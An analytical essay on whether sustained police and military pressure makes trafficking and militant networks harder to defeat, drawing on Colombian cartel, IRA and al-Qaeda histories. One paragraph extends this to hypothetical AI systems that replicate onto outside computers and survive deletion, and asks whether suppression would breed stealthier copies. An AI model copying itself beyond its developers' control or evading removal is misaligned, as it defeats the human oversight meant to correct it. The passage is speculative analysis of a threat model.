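# How sustained enforcement changes trafficking and militant networks, and whether suppression would harden a replicating AI population

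## How pressure could make an adversary harder to defeat

Police forces and armies often face opponents they can damage but cannot eliminate. American and Colombian agencies spent the 1980s and 1990s breaking up cocaine networks, and American forces spent much of the 2000s hunting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. Campaigns like these apply sustained pressure, meaning enforcement or military action that removes members, leaders or assets for years without eliminating the target. The groups that remain after a decade of it tend to be smaller, more scattered and more secretive than those present at the start, and they know more about how the authorities work. Scholars disagree about why this happens and whether it leaves the opponent stronger.

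The strong form of the claim is that pressure improves an adversary it fails to eliminate. Johnson (2009), in *Darwinian Selection in Asymmetric Warfare*, argues that a powerful army makes a weaker enemy more effective by attacking it. He borrows three conditions from biology: fighters vary in skill, the worse ones die or go to prison more often, and new recruits copy those who remain. Johnson holds that insurgents meet these conditions better than the army opposing them because they come from more varied backgrounds, die in far greater numbers, and stay on home ground for years while foreign soldiers leave after a short tour. *What Darwin Could Tell Us About the War on Drugs*, a commentary from the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, compares drug enforcement to the overuse of antibiotics. It argues that police catch inept traffickers and miss cunning ones, who then face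 less competition.

The weak form of the claim is that pressure makes an adversary change, and that the change also hampers it in some way. A gang that gives up telephones is harder to wiretap, but it is also slower to run. The political scientists Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones come close to this position in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008). They argue that scholars have listed the advantages of loose, hidden networks but neglected the drawbacks, and that pessimism about states' ability to fight them is premature.

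Both forms accept that an opponent under pressure will change. The strong form adds that the opponent gains more in evasion than it loses elsewhere, which is much harder to show. Johnson points out that in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968, the number of enemy soldiers killed for each American killed shows no clear trend, despite an enormous build-up of American troops. But the ratio would be flat if both sides were improving at the same rate or if neither was improving. Johnson presents the paper as an outline and leaves the measurement to later work.

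### Learning, selection and replacement

Several processes can turn a population of easy targets into a population of hard ones, and writers on the subject often don't distinguish between them.

Learning is a change in what a surviving group or agent does because of its own or others' experience. A driver who gets a speeding fine slows down on that road afterwards. Kenney (2006), in *From Pablo to Osama*, describes Colombian traffickers doing much the same thing: they turned experience into unwritten rules, such as never discussing business on the phone. (His term for the process in which traffickers and police each adjust to the other is competitive adaptation.)

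Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some kinds disappear faster, or reproduce more, than others. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates it with a food market. Buyers take the best tomatoes first, so the ones left in the evening are worse and sell for less. An anthropologist who notices the falling price supposes that tomatoes spoil quickly, but when she follows a single tomato, she finds that it hardly changes from one day to the next.

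Replacement occurs when new members or groups fill places that enforcement has emptied. It can keep an activity going even if the newcomers are no better at it than their predecessors. One Colombian police commander told Kenney that there were five or six would-be couriers for every smuggling trip. Arrests higher up also created openings. A courier whom Kenney calls Homero moved into distribution in the United States because his network needed someone there it could trust. He said such vacancies arose when somebody went to prison or quit.

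Heavy losses don't prove that selection is occurring. If an army kills at random, as in indiscriminate bombardment, the mix of good and bad fighters among the survivors stays the same. Johnson grants this, but still uses the number of insurgents killed to measure how strongly selection acts on them. He would need evidence that the dead differed from the survivors. His third condition also mixes different processes. Recruits who imitate experienced fighters are learning, and this learning passes on traits as inheritance does in biology. Adaptation could therefore be much faster in human groups, since a useful tactic can spread in days, without a new generation.

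### What hiding costs a group

According to Kenney, every criminal enterprise has to balance concealment against coordination. Staying hidden requires having few contacts and sharing little information, but moving a ton of cocaine takes a good deal of both. The usual responses to pressure shift this balance towards concealment, and each has drawbacks.

Decentralization means spreading decisions and functions over many units so that none is indispensable. Kenney contrasts "wheel" networks, in which a core group hires and directs the others, with "chain" networks, in which independent groups deal directly with one another. Police can badly disrupt a wheel by capturing its core leaders, while a chain has no core leaders to capture. But a chain often lacks anyone to settle quarrels or spread losses, and it may take longer to recover when police break up one of its groups.

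Decentralization does not reliably make a network more secure. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones describe Italian left-wing militants of the 1970s whose local leaders could recruit whole groups of supporters without checks from above. The state infiltrated them heavily, and many groups, including the Red Brigades, responded by becoming more centralized. German anarchists of the 1880s had a similar weakness that they never fixed. Police kept arresting the couriers who smuggled their banned newspaper, and one anarchist in London proposed giving the job to a small, trusted commission. Rival leaders objected, nobody had the authority to decide, and the arrests continued.

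Compartmentalization means limiting what each member knows, so that one arrest exposes few others. A smuggler in a large Cali network told Kenney that he never met the bosses and knew only two people in his own cell. But cells that can't talk to each other can't learn from each other's mistakes, so compartmentalization, one common response to pressure, slows learning, which is another. It can also wreck coordination. In October 1970 one cell of the Quebec Liberation Front kidnapped a British diplomat, and a second cell, apparently ill-informed about the plan, kidnapped the province's labour minister, Pierre Laporte. The cells then issued conflicting demands. Laporte died at his captors' hands, and the movement lost its popular support as a result.

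A countermeasure is a practice that a group adopts to blunt a particular enforcement method, and groups often copy countermeasures from one another. Johnson cites reports that bomb designs first seen in Chechnya later appeared in Iraq and Afghanistan. An American Air Force officer he spoke to estimated that insurgents in one area needed only 14 days to adapt to a new tactic. Copying takes little effort, but it has limits. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones note that bomb recipes on the internet are often too imprecise to use, and that advanced skills require expert teachers. This teaching usually happens in training camps, which an air force can find.

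Some groups do not adapt to pressure at all. In a Montreal case that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones take from the criminologists Carlo Morselli and Katia Petit, police seized a drug network's shipments for two years but left the network in place to gather intelligence. The traffickers blamed one another and took wilder risks to make up their losses, and the network collapsed. The case is a nearly pure example of sustained pressure, and it counts against the strong claim that such pressure produces better smugglers.

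### A worked example

Selection alone can raise the share of careful trafficking groups, even if no group ever changes its habits. Suppose there are 100 groups. Fifty are careless, and the police remove half of these each year. The other fifty are careful, and the police remove a tenth of these each year.

In the first year the police remove 25 careless groups and 5 careful ones, or 30% of the total. That leaves 25 careless and 45 careful. After a second year at the same rates, 12.5 careless and 40.5 careful groups remain on average, or 53 in all. The average removal rate has then fallen from 30% to about 19%, because the police remove 50% of careless groups a year but only 10% of careful ones, and the careless share of the population has dropped from a half to under a quarter.

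That figure might mislead an official into concluding that the traffickers had become cleverer or the police less effective. No group has learned anything, and there are fewer groups of both kinds than before. Vaupel and Yashin warn of this kind of illusion. They observe that finding a given amount of oil took more and more effort over a century, and that this could happen even while geologists were becoming more expert, because people found the easy fields first.

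Now suppose the surviving groups double after each year's removals, by splitting or by training imitators, and each new group keeps its parent's habits. The careless groups fall from 50 to 25 each year and double back to 50. The careful groups fall from 50 to 45 and double to 90 in the first year, then fall to 81 and double to 162 in the second.

| | Careless | Careful | Total | Removal rate in the coming year |
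|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | 30% |
| Two years, no new groups | 12.5 | 40.5 | 53 | 19% |
| Two years, survivors double | 50 | 162 | 212 | 19% |

The last column is the same in both cases because doubling multiplies both kinds of group equally. It raises the number of opponents from 53 to 212 without making the average group harder to catch. Selection alone leaves fewer opponents, but it becomes dangerous when combined with reproduction or recruitment. Johnson concedes that without new recruits, the stronger side can win even as the average enemy fighter improves, because there are fewer and fewer of them.

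If the police remove a share *r* of some kind of group each year and each survivor becomes *m* groups, that kind grows when *m* × (1 − *r*) is greater than 1. With doubling, the break-even removal rate is 50%, which is why the number of careless groups stays constant. The careful groups lose only 10% a year, so their survivors need to grow by only about 11% to keep their numbers steady. Unless some group invents a better way to avoid removal, selection can lower the average removal rate towards 10% but never below it, because nothing in the example creates a group more careful than the most careful groups at the start.

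Recruitment can also sustain an adversary without any selection. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, model 150 cartels whose numbers rise through recruitment and fall through arrests, killings by rivals, and internal splits and dropouts. They estimate that in 2021 the cartels recruited 19,300 people while losing 6,500 to conflict and 5,700 to arrest. Without about 350 to 370 recruits a week, the cartels would have collapsed. Members in the model don't differ in ways that affect their chance of arrest, and they don't learn, so recruitment sustains the cartels only by replacing lost members.

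In the study's projections, cartel membership grows 26% by 2027 on current trends but 6% if arrests double, so doubling arrests removes about three quarters of the expected growth. Halving recruitment does better still, shrinking the cartels by 11%. The arrest projections seem at odds with the abstract's statement that more arrests would lead to more cartel members, which sounds like support for the strong claim. Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law...*, makes this objection and also attacks the model's premise. The model's estimates depend on an assumption that cartel members account for 10% of the country's killings and disappearances and 5% of its imprisonments. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues vary the resulting totals and get a range of 160,000 to 185,000 members, but nobody has a direct count to check it against.

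### Telling the processes apart

A falling capture rate could therefore result from learning, selection or replacement. A researcher would have to follow individual groups to tell these apart. If groups are learning, the same group changes its practices after it suffers a loss or hears of another group's. If selection is at work, each group keeps its practices, and the groups that disappeared already differed from the survivors before the pressure began. If groups are being replaced, entry dates will show new groups appearing soon after old ones disappear.

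Vaupel and Yashin suggest suspecting selection when evidence about individuals diverges from the trend for the population. Their example is released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. Each prisoner's risk may be constant, and the rate may fall because the incorrigible return to prison early, leaving the reformed as a growing share of those still free. Johnson's proposed tests are less useful for distinguishing selection from learning. He predicts that selection will reduce numbers until recruits arrive, narrow the variation among fighters and shift the average. But learning could also produce the last two effects if every group copies the same successful trick.

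Researchers need a record of how every trafficking and militant group behaved, including those that failed in their first month. No such record exists, so they risk survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole population by the members that lasted long enough to be studied. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones quote the political scientist Miles Kahler's observation that successful networks are easy to spot and failed ones much less so. Histories of famous cartels will include many groups that adapted and few that did not, whatever the true proportions.

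Police files have the opposite bias, because careless groups fill them and the most careful may never appear. Kenney's interviews have both problems, because some of his informants had long careers in the trade and then got caught; he interviewed one in a federal prison in Florida. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones also rely on prominent networks, and acknowledge that they did not choose them at random. They argue that famous networks should show the network form at its best, so weaknesses found there count for more. That seems right, and their cases establish that hiding has drawbacks, but they cannot show how often those drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

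The same question arises about AI systems that copy themselves onto computers outside their developers' control and keep running there, which remains hypothetical as far as public reports show. Defenders might delete most of the copies month after month and never reach the last one. Whether this would leave stealthier and hardier copies behind depends on how fast the copies multiply compared with how fast defenders delete them, and on whether they differ in ways that they pass on. A trafficker has to find and train recruits, whereas a program needs only another computer that can run it, and each copy starts with all of the original's knowledge. But exact copies also share every weakness of the original, and selection can't favor hardier copies if all of them are identical.

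## Case histories of drug traffickers

By the end of the 1990s, Colombian and American agencies had jailed or killed most of the famous leaders of the Colombian cocaine trade, but the country was producing more cocaine than ever. To find out why, Kenney interviewed police, intelligence officers and former traffickers, some of them in prison. He combined their accounts with trial testimony, memoirs and government reports, and concluded that the trade survived partly because traffickers learn.

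### How traffickers and police learn from each other

Kenney's article *La capacidad de aprendizaje de las Organizaciones colombianas de narcotráfico*, which came before the book, breaks learning into three steps. A group tries various tactics, its members gather and store information about which ones worked, and the group keeps those and drops the rest. The process usually starts with a failure. It counts as learning by the group only if the lesson enters the group's routines or records, where it can outlast the person who first drew it.

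Kenney's best example comes from the memoirs of Max Mermelstein, an American who arranged shipments for the Medellín trafficker Jorge Luis Ochoa. In late 1981 American aircraft forced one of Mermelstein's planes to land, and he lost several million dollars' worth of cocaine. His crew then devised another delivery method, tested it with dummy loads and taught it to colleagues in Colombia. The authorities arrested Mermelstein in 1985, but the Medellín group kept using the method and other groups adopted it. Kenney doesn't know how it spread between groups, though he thinks word of mouth is more likely than written instructions.

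The Cali organization of the brothers Miguel and Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela kept computerized accounts and gave staff at its American safe houses a manual on passing for ordinary suburbanites. After a two-year investigation called Green Ice led to many arrests, Cali's leaders jointly paid for a unit to study what had gone wrong. Their American lawyers read court cases for the same purpose.

The group's paperwork also helped the police. They found the accounts when they arrested its chief accountant in 1994, and a year later they caught Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela and found records of payments to public figures, several of whom went to prison. The group had also compiled the number plates of the police unit hunting its leaders, but the retired colonel who had run that unit told Kenney that the traffickers got the list too late for it to help them.

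The agencies adapted too. When they realized that most cocaine was reaching Florida in small planes, they increased surveillance and seized more of the drug. Traffickers then moved to other routes and vehicles. Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela tried to supervise every detail of his business by telephone, so American agents recorded the calls and used them in several successful prosecutions.

Kenney thinks traffickers usually adjust faster than the agencies chasing them. Romero Cevallos (2010), reviewing the book, picks out two main reasons. Traffickers need less information than the agencies because they choose when and where to act. Their decisions also pass through a few managers, while police decisions pass through a bureaucracy bound by laws and procedures. The agencies have more money and force, and they can share what they know more freely. But Kenney argues that governments fall into "competency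 traps", repeating the militarized operations they know how to run without asking whether these can work.

Traffickers can adjust quickly without improving, though. A smuggler who changes route every year because the police keep finding the old one may be no better off than when he started. Kenney points out that American cocaine prices fell between the 1980s and the early 1990s, which shows that plenty of cocaine was getting through. But replacement alone could have had the same result.

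### From Medellín and Cali to hundreds of small groups

In the 1980s about ten organizations, the best known in Medellín and Cali, were at the centre of the Colombian drug trade. Over the following decade the authorities captured or killed their leaders. Felbab-Brown (2013), in *Despite Its Siren Song, High-Value Targeting Doesn’t Fit All*, counts the campaigns against Medellín and Cali among the key successes of targeting leaders. By the late 1990s several hundred small groups had taken over. The figures below come from Kenney, who relied on an American government economist for the large organizations and mainly on Colombian police sources for the small ones.

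| | Large organizations, 1980s to mid-1990s | Successors, late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 10 | 350 to 438 |
| Typical size | 100 to 200 full-time employees | Often 10 to 15 members |
| Work | Coordinating the whole chain from coca base to export | One stage, such as refining |
| Route to the United States | Mostly their own shipments | Often left to Mexican organizations |
| Records | Accounts, manuals, databases | Mostly word of mouth |

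Knowledge became scattered along with the work. In a large organization, the leaders could see the whole chain, even if their employees couldn't. A cell head whom Kenney calls Arturo made the daily decisions in the United States, but every week or ten days he travelled to Colombia to settle policy with one of the network's four leaders. In a group that only refines cocaine, nobody can see the whole chain, so the police learn less from an arrest there. Some information still passes between cells, because relatives and friends who work in different cells talk to each other.

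The small groups earned less in exchange for this safety, because they gave up the lucrative American end of the business and handled less of the rest. Kenney calls this double-loop learning, a term from organization theory for a change in a group's goals and not just its methods. In his account, traffickers who had watched the large organizations fall decided to put survival ahead of profit, and the break-up of the industry was a deliberate strategy.

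The evidence that traffickers deliberately kept their groups small is weak. It comes largely from Colombian and American police intelligence officials, who could see that groups were getting smaller but had to infer the motive. Many of the new leaders had been junior operatives or middle managers in the old organizations, and they may have run small businesses because they lacked the money and contacts to run large ones. Officials also told Kenney that some leaders rented or sold their routes to trusted subordinates. These transfers look more like replacement, with the know-how passing to the new owners.

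Capturing a leader did not always stop him, either. Pablo Escobar, the most famous of the Medellín traffickers, surrendered in 1991 under a deal described in The Nation's *‘Targeted Killings’ Are a Drug Dealer’s Best Friend*, and then ran his business for a year from a prison of his own design. In small family groups, though, the boss may be irreplaceable, and his arrest can end the group. But these groups handle so little cocaine that the trade as a whole barely suffers.

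The contrast between the two periods is also easy to overstate. Even at the height of their power, the ten large organizations supplied about 60% of the cocaine reaching American and European markets, and other suppliers provided the rest. In the book, Kenney argues that cartels in the strict sense, monopolies that limit production and fix prices, never existed in Colombia, and that hundreds of independent groups operated throughout. If he is right, the police removed the most visible organizations from a trade that was already fragmented.

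The cocaine trade did not shrink as trafficking groups became smaller. American government estimates put Colombian production at 35 metric tons in 1987, 60 tons in 1992 and 165 tons in 1998. The authorities destroyed 19,000 hectares of coca in 1997 alone, compared with 5,714 hectares from 1986 to 1993. The production estimates cover only Colombia, so any production that moved there from Peru or Bolivia would appear as growth.

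The trade has kept fragmenting since then, for reasons that have less to do with arrests and don't depend on police having weeded out any traffickers. In *How the Weak Won the War on Drugs*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Damian Gariglio writes that when the FARC guerrillas made peace with the government in 2016, the state failed to fill the gap they left in the coca-growing regions they had controlled, and smaller groups moved in. New markets in Europe, Asia and Oceania and a boom in coca growing also let smaller players enter the business.

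Gariglio does think traffickers have learned one thing, that violence provokes a crackdown. He argues that the new traffickers bribe officials, whereas Escobar's generation murdered them. But he gives no figures for bribery, and the Cali organization was already paying politicians in the 1990s.

### Whether enforcement breeds better traffickers

Sanho Tree, who wrote the Institute for Policy Studies commentary comparing policing to the overuse of antibiotics, attributes the same history to selection. He argues that the destruction of the Medellín and Cali groups made room for hundreds of smaller, more efficient operations, and that American policy has bred "super-traffickers". He repeated the argument a decade later in The New York Times' *The war on drugs breeds crafty traffickers* (2018). Brookings Institution's *Drugs and drones* describes a similar process, in which police weed out the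 least competent traffickers and leave "the toughest, meanest, leanest, and most adaptable" groups.

The Colombian record fits this poorly, because the Medellín and Cali organizations were among the most successful traffickers when the police brought them down. They drew attention because they were large and conspicuous. If anything, the campaign favoured small, obscure groups, which weren't necessarily better at smuggling. At the bottom of the trade, the police tend to arrest couriers and street dealers because their jobs expose them most, so skill isn't the main factor there either.

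Tree adds that seizures push up prices and that the higher profits draw more people into trafficking. That is hard to reconcile with the fall in American prices that Kenney reports. Enforcement may have kept cocaine more expensive than it would otherwise have been, but rising prices can't have drawn people in while prices were falling.

Interviews with prisoners also count against the idea that police catch only the careless. For *Drug Smugglers on Drug Smuggling*, Decker and Chapman (2008) interviewed 34 convicted smugglers, most of them once major operators. According to ASU News' *Professor’s book delivers facts on drug smuggling*, each was in prison for smuggling at least 800 pounds of cocaine, and one for 10,000 pounds. Their sentences averaged 18 years. They described how they had escaped detection earlier, so they were not incompetent. However, smugglers more skilled than any of them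 may have stayed free.

The economist Peter Reuter's explanation for small groups does not rely on selection. In the mid-1970s he and Jonathan Rubinstein studied illegal betting and loansharking in New York, markets that officials believed the Mafia controlled. They found many small, often short-lived businesses competing with one another. One group of bookmakers tried to fix prices and failed because it could not identify and coerce all of its rivals. Reuter drew on this research in his book *Disorganized Crime* (1983) and made the general case in *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), an essay published by the National Institute of Justice.

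His argument starts from three consequences of making a product illegal. Courts won't enforce contracts, the police can seize assets, and everyone involved risks arrest. The business owner's staff then become his greatest danger, because the police go easy on a minor figure who informs on a bigger one. The owner protects himself by keeping few people close to him and telling them little, and he secures their loyalty with high wages, threats or family ties. These precautions become harder as the business grows.

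The owner of an illegal business also can't easily borrow money to expand. No reputable auditor will vouch for his books, so an outside lender can't tell whether a loan is safe. Because he or his workers might go to prison at any time, long-term planning makes little sense and training workers is seldom worthwhile. Reuter mentions an undercover policeman who rose quickly in an illegal lottery and credited his success to turning up on time.

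Reuter claims only that illegal businesses will be smaller than their legal equivalents, and he allows for exceptions where a single police agency can sell protection to one group. New York's bookmakers faced light penalties and were still small, so small trafficking groups in Colombia are not by themselves evidence that decades of pressure have produced hardier traffickers. On this view, the large Cali organization is the case that needs a special explanation.

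Selection also has little effect on short-lived businesses unless their skills survive them. In Colombia the skills often survived because people moved between groups. A former trafficker told Kenney that when the police arrested one man, his associates went to work for another group. Prisoners in Decker and Chapman's study similarly described networks of small, self-contained cells in which each person knew only those he dealt with directly, and an arrested member was not hard to replace.

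The small firms Reuter describes have weaknesses too. Marijuana importers bought their flights from independent operators, so drug agents set up fake air-transport companies and waited for customers. Adaptable opponents also do not always win. The Brookings Institution article cites Somali piracy, which fell sharply once ships had safe rooms and navies patrolled intensively.

### Home-made vessels and encrypted phones

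A semi-submersible is a boat that rides so low that little of it shows above the water. By about 2000, Kenney was already listing such boats among the replacements for the small planes that the authorities had learned to spot. Smugglers used local knowledge to build them and copied ideas from one another, while the Colombian navy developed its own ways to find them.

Semi-submersible crews facing capture could sink their boats and the evidence with them. In 2008 the US Congress responded by making it a crime to operate a stateless semi-submersible with intent to evade detection, whether or not anyone recovered drugs. Smugglers have since begun using unmanned submersibles to bring cocaine to Europe, according to a press report quoted by the Cato Institute (2026). A home-made semi-submersible is slower than a speedboat and more dangerous for its crew, but designs varied between builders, so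 capturing one did not reveal all the others.

Encrypted phones were different because thousands of criminals relied on the same product. Services such as EncroChat and Sky ECC sold modified handsets and promised that the police couldn't read their users' messages. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into EncroChat, which had roughly 60,000 users, and read messages for about two months. Many users then switched to Sky ECC, and by early 2021 Belgian, French and Dutch police were reading messages there too. By mid-2023 Europol, the European Union's police agency, credited the EncroChat operation with more than 6,500 arrests.

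This reverses the pattern that Tree describes. People who paid for encrypted phones were more careful than those who used ordinary ones, and the police caught them through those phones. A countermeasure that everyone copies may protect careful groups for years and then expose all of them in the same month. It can also undo compartmentalization, because a breached phone service exposes people who have never met.

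### Strikes on suspected drug boats

In September 2025 American forces began destroying boats they suspected of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific, and killed most of the people aboard. The campaign is part of a wider shift in American counterterrorism towards Latin American cartels. In *From Kandahar to Jalisco*, Jenkins (2026) accepts that the United States could push harder against the cartels, but finds both lessons and warnings in the war on terrorism.

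Evidence of how traffickers have responded is thin, and much of the discussion is prediction. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review predicts that traffickers will reconfigure their operations as pressure grows, because they have done so before. That may well be right, but the article deals with fentanyl, which enters the United States mainly by land from Mexico. A drop in the number of suspicious boats could mean that crews had given up or that they had moved to other routes and less visible vessels, and only the first would reduce the supply of drugs.

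Riskier sea voyages would probably have little effect on retail prices. Aziani (2026), in a survey of Reuter's later work, describes enforcement as a "stochastic tax", a cost that falls on traffickers at random, and notes that costs near the source are small compared with the retail markup. Reuter's 1985 essay puts the markup on heroin at as much as 100 times. At that ratio, heroin that costs $1 at the source sells for $100, and if the source cost doubles and dealers pass on the extra dollar, the buyer pays $101. Riskier voyages would matter more than this because sea transport comes later in the chain than production, but transport costs would still be only one part of the final price.

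Destroying a boat with its crew also deprives the police of potential informants and any phones and papers the crew carried. In Reuter's account, traffickers have to stay small because any captured employee might inform on his boss.

European authorities have stepped up seizures at the major ports, but cocaine has become cheaper and stronger. According to figures from the EU's drugs agency in a press report quoted by the Cato Institute, street prices fell by an average of 18% between 2014 and 2024 while purity rose by 44%, which implies that pure cocaine became about 43% cheaper. Traffickers responded to the port seizures with drop-offs at sea, and Europol's acting chief, Jürgen Ebner, told the reporters that "there's always a new modus operandi". This is evidence that traffickers adapted, but not that their organizations fragmented, because a few large organizations could have produced the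 same prices as hundreds of small ones.

### What prisoners and court files reveal

Interviews are good evidence of learning, because a former trafficker can explain what his group changed and why. They are weaker evidence of how the trade is organized, because someone who knew two colleagues cannot say whether anyone was coordinating the rest. Decker and Chapman found that smuggling networks are usually unconnected, but prisoners from a well-compartmentalized organization might describe it that way even if somebody at the top coordinated it. Kenney acknowledges that some members of large organizations may not have known that they belonged to one.

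Court files probably err in the other direction. Defendants can earn leniency by helping prosecutors convict leaders, which gives them a motive to exaggerate how much their superiors controlled. Mermelstein became a government informant after his arrest, and the Cali accountant was the star witness at a trial in Miami.

The messages from EncroChat and Sky ECC avoid some of these problems, because people wrote them while doing business and thought nobody else was reading. But they cover only the groups that used those phones, and the public sees mainly the messages that prosecutors chose to use in court.

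People who leave the trade are the hardest to study, because a smuggler who quits after a close call leaves no trial transcript and has good reason to avoid researchers. Kenney found that many traffickers retire because of stress, family trouble or a brush with the law, and that crackdowns force some networks to cancel shipments and lay people off. In those cases, pressure weakened the networks.

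## Case histories of terrorist and insurgent groups

Hiding should cause more problems for militant groups than for traffickers, who do best when nobody notices them. A militant group needs people to notice its violence, and it must also stop its members from attacking the wrong targets, because such attacks can reduce its support. The histories of the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) and al-Qaeda mostly fit this expectation.

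### The Provisional IRA's move to cells

The IRA fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. In the early 1970s it copied the structure of a regular army, with brigades, battalions and companies. Each company was based in a neighbourhood where many residents knew who its members were. From about 1976 the British government relied more on the police, who could hold suspects for up to seven days, and on courts without juries, which convicted many people based on their confessions. Because the members of a company knew one another, a man who talked could identify many of the others.

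In December 1977 Irish police arrested the IRA's chief of staff, Seamus Twomey, and found a paper in which the leadership admitted that detention was breaking its members and proposed a system of small cells. The IRA introduced the cells over the next few years, more thoroughly in the cities than in some rural areas. This is a clear case of learning, because the leaders identified a weakness and ordered a remedy.

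Reorganizing into cells limited what the IRA could do. A cell of a few people could not patrol a neighbourhood or find work for hundreds of volunteers, so the group had fewer active members and depended more on each of them. Deaths in the conflict fell from about 300 in 1976 to fewer than 120 in 1977 and never returned to the earlier level. The reorganization can't explain much of this fall, because most of it came before the cells were in place and loyalist groups were also killing fewer people.

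The smaller IRA was still dangerous. On one day in August 1979 it killed 18 British soldiers near Warrenpoint and, in a separate attack, Lord Mountbatten, a cousin of the Queen. It went on fighting until the 1990s. Of the militant cases here, this one comes closest to supporting the strong claim that pressure improves an opponent it fails to eliminate. But the IRA also gained weapons from Libya and public sympathy from the hunger strikes of 1981, and either could have prolonged the campaign even if the IRA had not reorganized into cells.

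The cells also leaked information. In the early 1980s several members turned informer and testified against dozens of their former comrades. A British agent codenamed Stakeknife worked inside the IRA's internal security unit, which was meant to find informers. A compartmentalized group needs someone to investigate leaks, and that person has to ask questions in every compartment. Stakeknife's position therefore gave the agent a view of the organization that no ordinary member had.

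### Al-Qaeda after it lost Afghanistan

Al-Qaeda was much more centralized before 2001 than its reputation suggests. From 1996 it had a safe base in Afghanistan, where members and allied groups submitted proposals to a council under Osama bin Laden. The council chose a few and supported them with money, training and tactical help. The Nairobi cell took part in the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa. Its leader wrote in a memo, cited by Calvert Jones in *Al-Qaeda's Innovative Improvisers* (2006), that his crew did not want to know how plans were made because "we are just implementers".

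In late 2001 American and allied forces overthrew the Taliban government, which had sheltered al-Qaeda, and destroyed al-Qaeda's camps. The survivors scattered. Measured by further attacks, al-Qaeda adapted very fast. Attacks by people with some connection to the group resumed within months, on a synagogue in Tunisia in April 2002 and then in Indonesia, Kenya and elsewhere.

But the new structure was mostly unplanned. In *The Bin Laden Papers* (2022), the historian Nelly Lahoud argues that the invasion crippled al-Qaeda. She worked from files that American forces took from bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, when they killed him in 2011. On her reading, bin Laden lost touch with his lieutenants for about three years, then learned of the organization's weakness and failures from letters that began to reach him again in 2004. He kept proposing large attacks on the United States that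 al-Qaeda could not carry out.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones reach a similar judgement from public sources. They find that nearly all jihadist attacks after September 2001 hit soft, non-governmental targets, and that local groups started them with little involvement from al-Qaeda's leaders. Only one member of the cell that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 had trained in the camps. Three of the cell's thirteen bombs failed to explode, and one of these led the police to arrests within days. The cell had also dealt with several police informants while looking for weapons and recruits.

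The plotters who attacked Casablanca in May 2003 had trained on weekend camping trips. They tried to set off five bombs at once, as al-Qaeda's own teams might have done, but only one caused mass casualties. One attacker may have got lost and blown himself up in the wrong place.

This amateurism arose partly because al-Qaeda could no longer turn people away. By some estimates it had picked only 10% to 30% of its trainees for formal membership. Zuhair al-Tubaiti told the Moroccan police that the group had rejected him for a mission. After al-Qaeda lost its base, he planned an attack on American ships in the Strait of Gibraltar anyway. The Moroccans arrested him, and he gave up information that damaged the wider organization. The camps had selected for competence until the invasion, so in this case pressure probably lowered the average quality of the people acting in al-Qaeda's name.

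The failed plots after 2001 are uncertain evidence that losing its base made al-Qaeda less competent. The group also bungled operations while it had the base. In 2000 its men overloaded a boat with explosives, and it began to sink before reaching an American warship. After 2001 the police of many countries were looking much harder, so plotters would have failed more often even if their skills had not changed. Amateurs also killed many people. The Madrid bombs killed about 190, and the cell that killed some 200 in Bali in October 2002 apparently chose its target and carried out the attack without central direction.

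Al-Qaeda's wider movement could still be strong when its centre was weak. In 2004 Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led a militant group in Iraq, took al-Qaeda's name for it. Jones describes the alliance as a practical bargain that gave Zarqawi a famous brand and al-Qaeda a presence in Iraq. Zarqawi's organization later became the Islamic State, broke with al-Qaeda, and in 2014 captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones wrote in 2008, so they could not have considered the group's later success. That success does not contradict their account of al-Qaeda's core, but it shows that a franchise can flourish in a local war while its parent is close to helpless.

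### Advice on surviving drones

The United States began killing militants in Pakistan's tribal areas with drones in 2004, and the strikes became frequent from the middle of 2008. Loidolt (2024), in *Lethal Targeting and Adaptation Failure in Terrorist Groups*, uses the Arabic letters from Abbottabad to study how al-Qaeda responded. Its written response began at once, and the documents he cites include security rules from July or August 2008, another security message from the spring of 2010, a security committee's report from that May, and two papers on countering "spy planes" from that summer.

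Loidolt argues that the documents kept coming because members did not follow the advice. In his account, leaders can learn over time which countermeasures make surveillance less effective, but lower-level members resist using them, so leaders have to enforce their use. Enforcement requires people to monitor members and money to pay for monitoring and discipline, and a decentralized group that is short of funds has neither. As the other side's surveillance improves, each lapse does more damage. He thinks the letters support this explanation.

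He does not explain why members resist, at least in the summary of his argument, but it is probably because a precaution inconveniences the person who takes it, while much of the benefit goes to colleagues whom his carelessness would have exposed. Similar behaviour is common in workplaces with safety rules.

The rules also did not protect the leaders who drafted them. Mustafa Abu al-Yazid, who wrote many of the letters Loidolt cites, died in a drone strike in May 2010, the same month as the security committee's report. Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, who wrote the two papers on spy planes, died in another strike in August 2011.

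Al-Qaeda's affiliates also shared advice of this kind. In early 2013 French-led forces drove al-Qaeda's North African branch out of Timbuktu, in northern Mali, and Associated Press reporters found a sheet of tips on avoiding drones among the papers the fighters left behind. A member of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had written the tips, and an extremist website had published them in June 2011. They reached the North African branch in under two years, before drones were used against it in any serious way.

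The fighters in Mali could read about a threat that had so far fallen only on others. Selection can't prepare a group this way, because it works only on a population that is already losing members to the threat. If militants learn from one another's losses, a campaign against one group can prepare others that have never suffered from it. But the sheet of advice found on the floor proves only that the advice circulated. Nobody knows how many fighters in Timbuktu had read it or changed anything because of it, and al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan could not get their own men to follow better advice.

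### Why some groups learn and others fail

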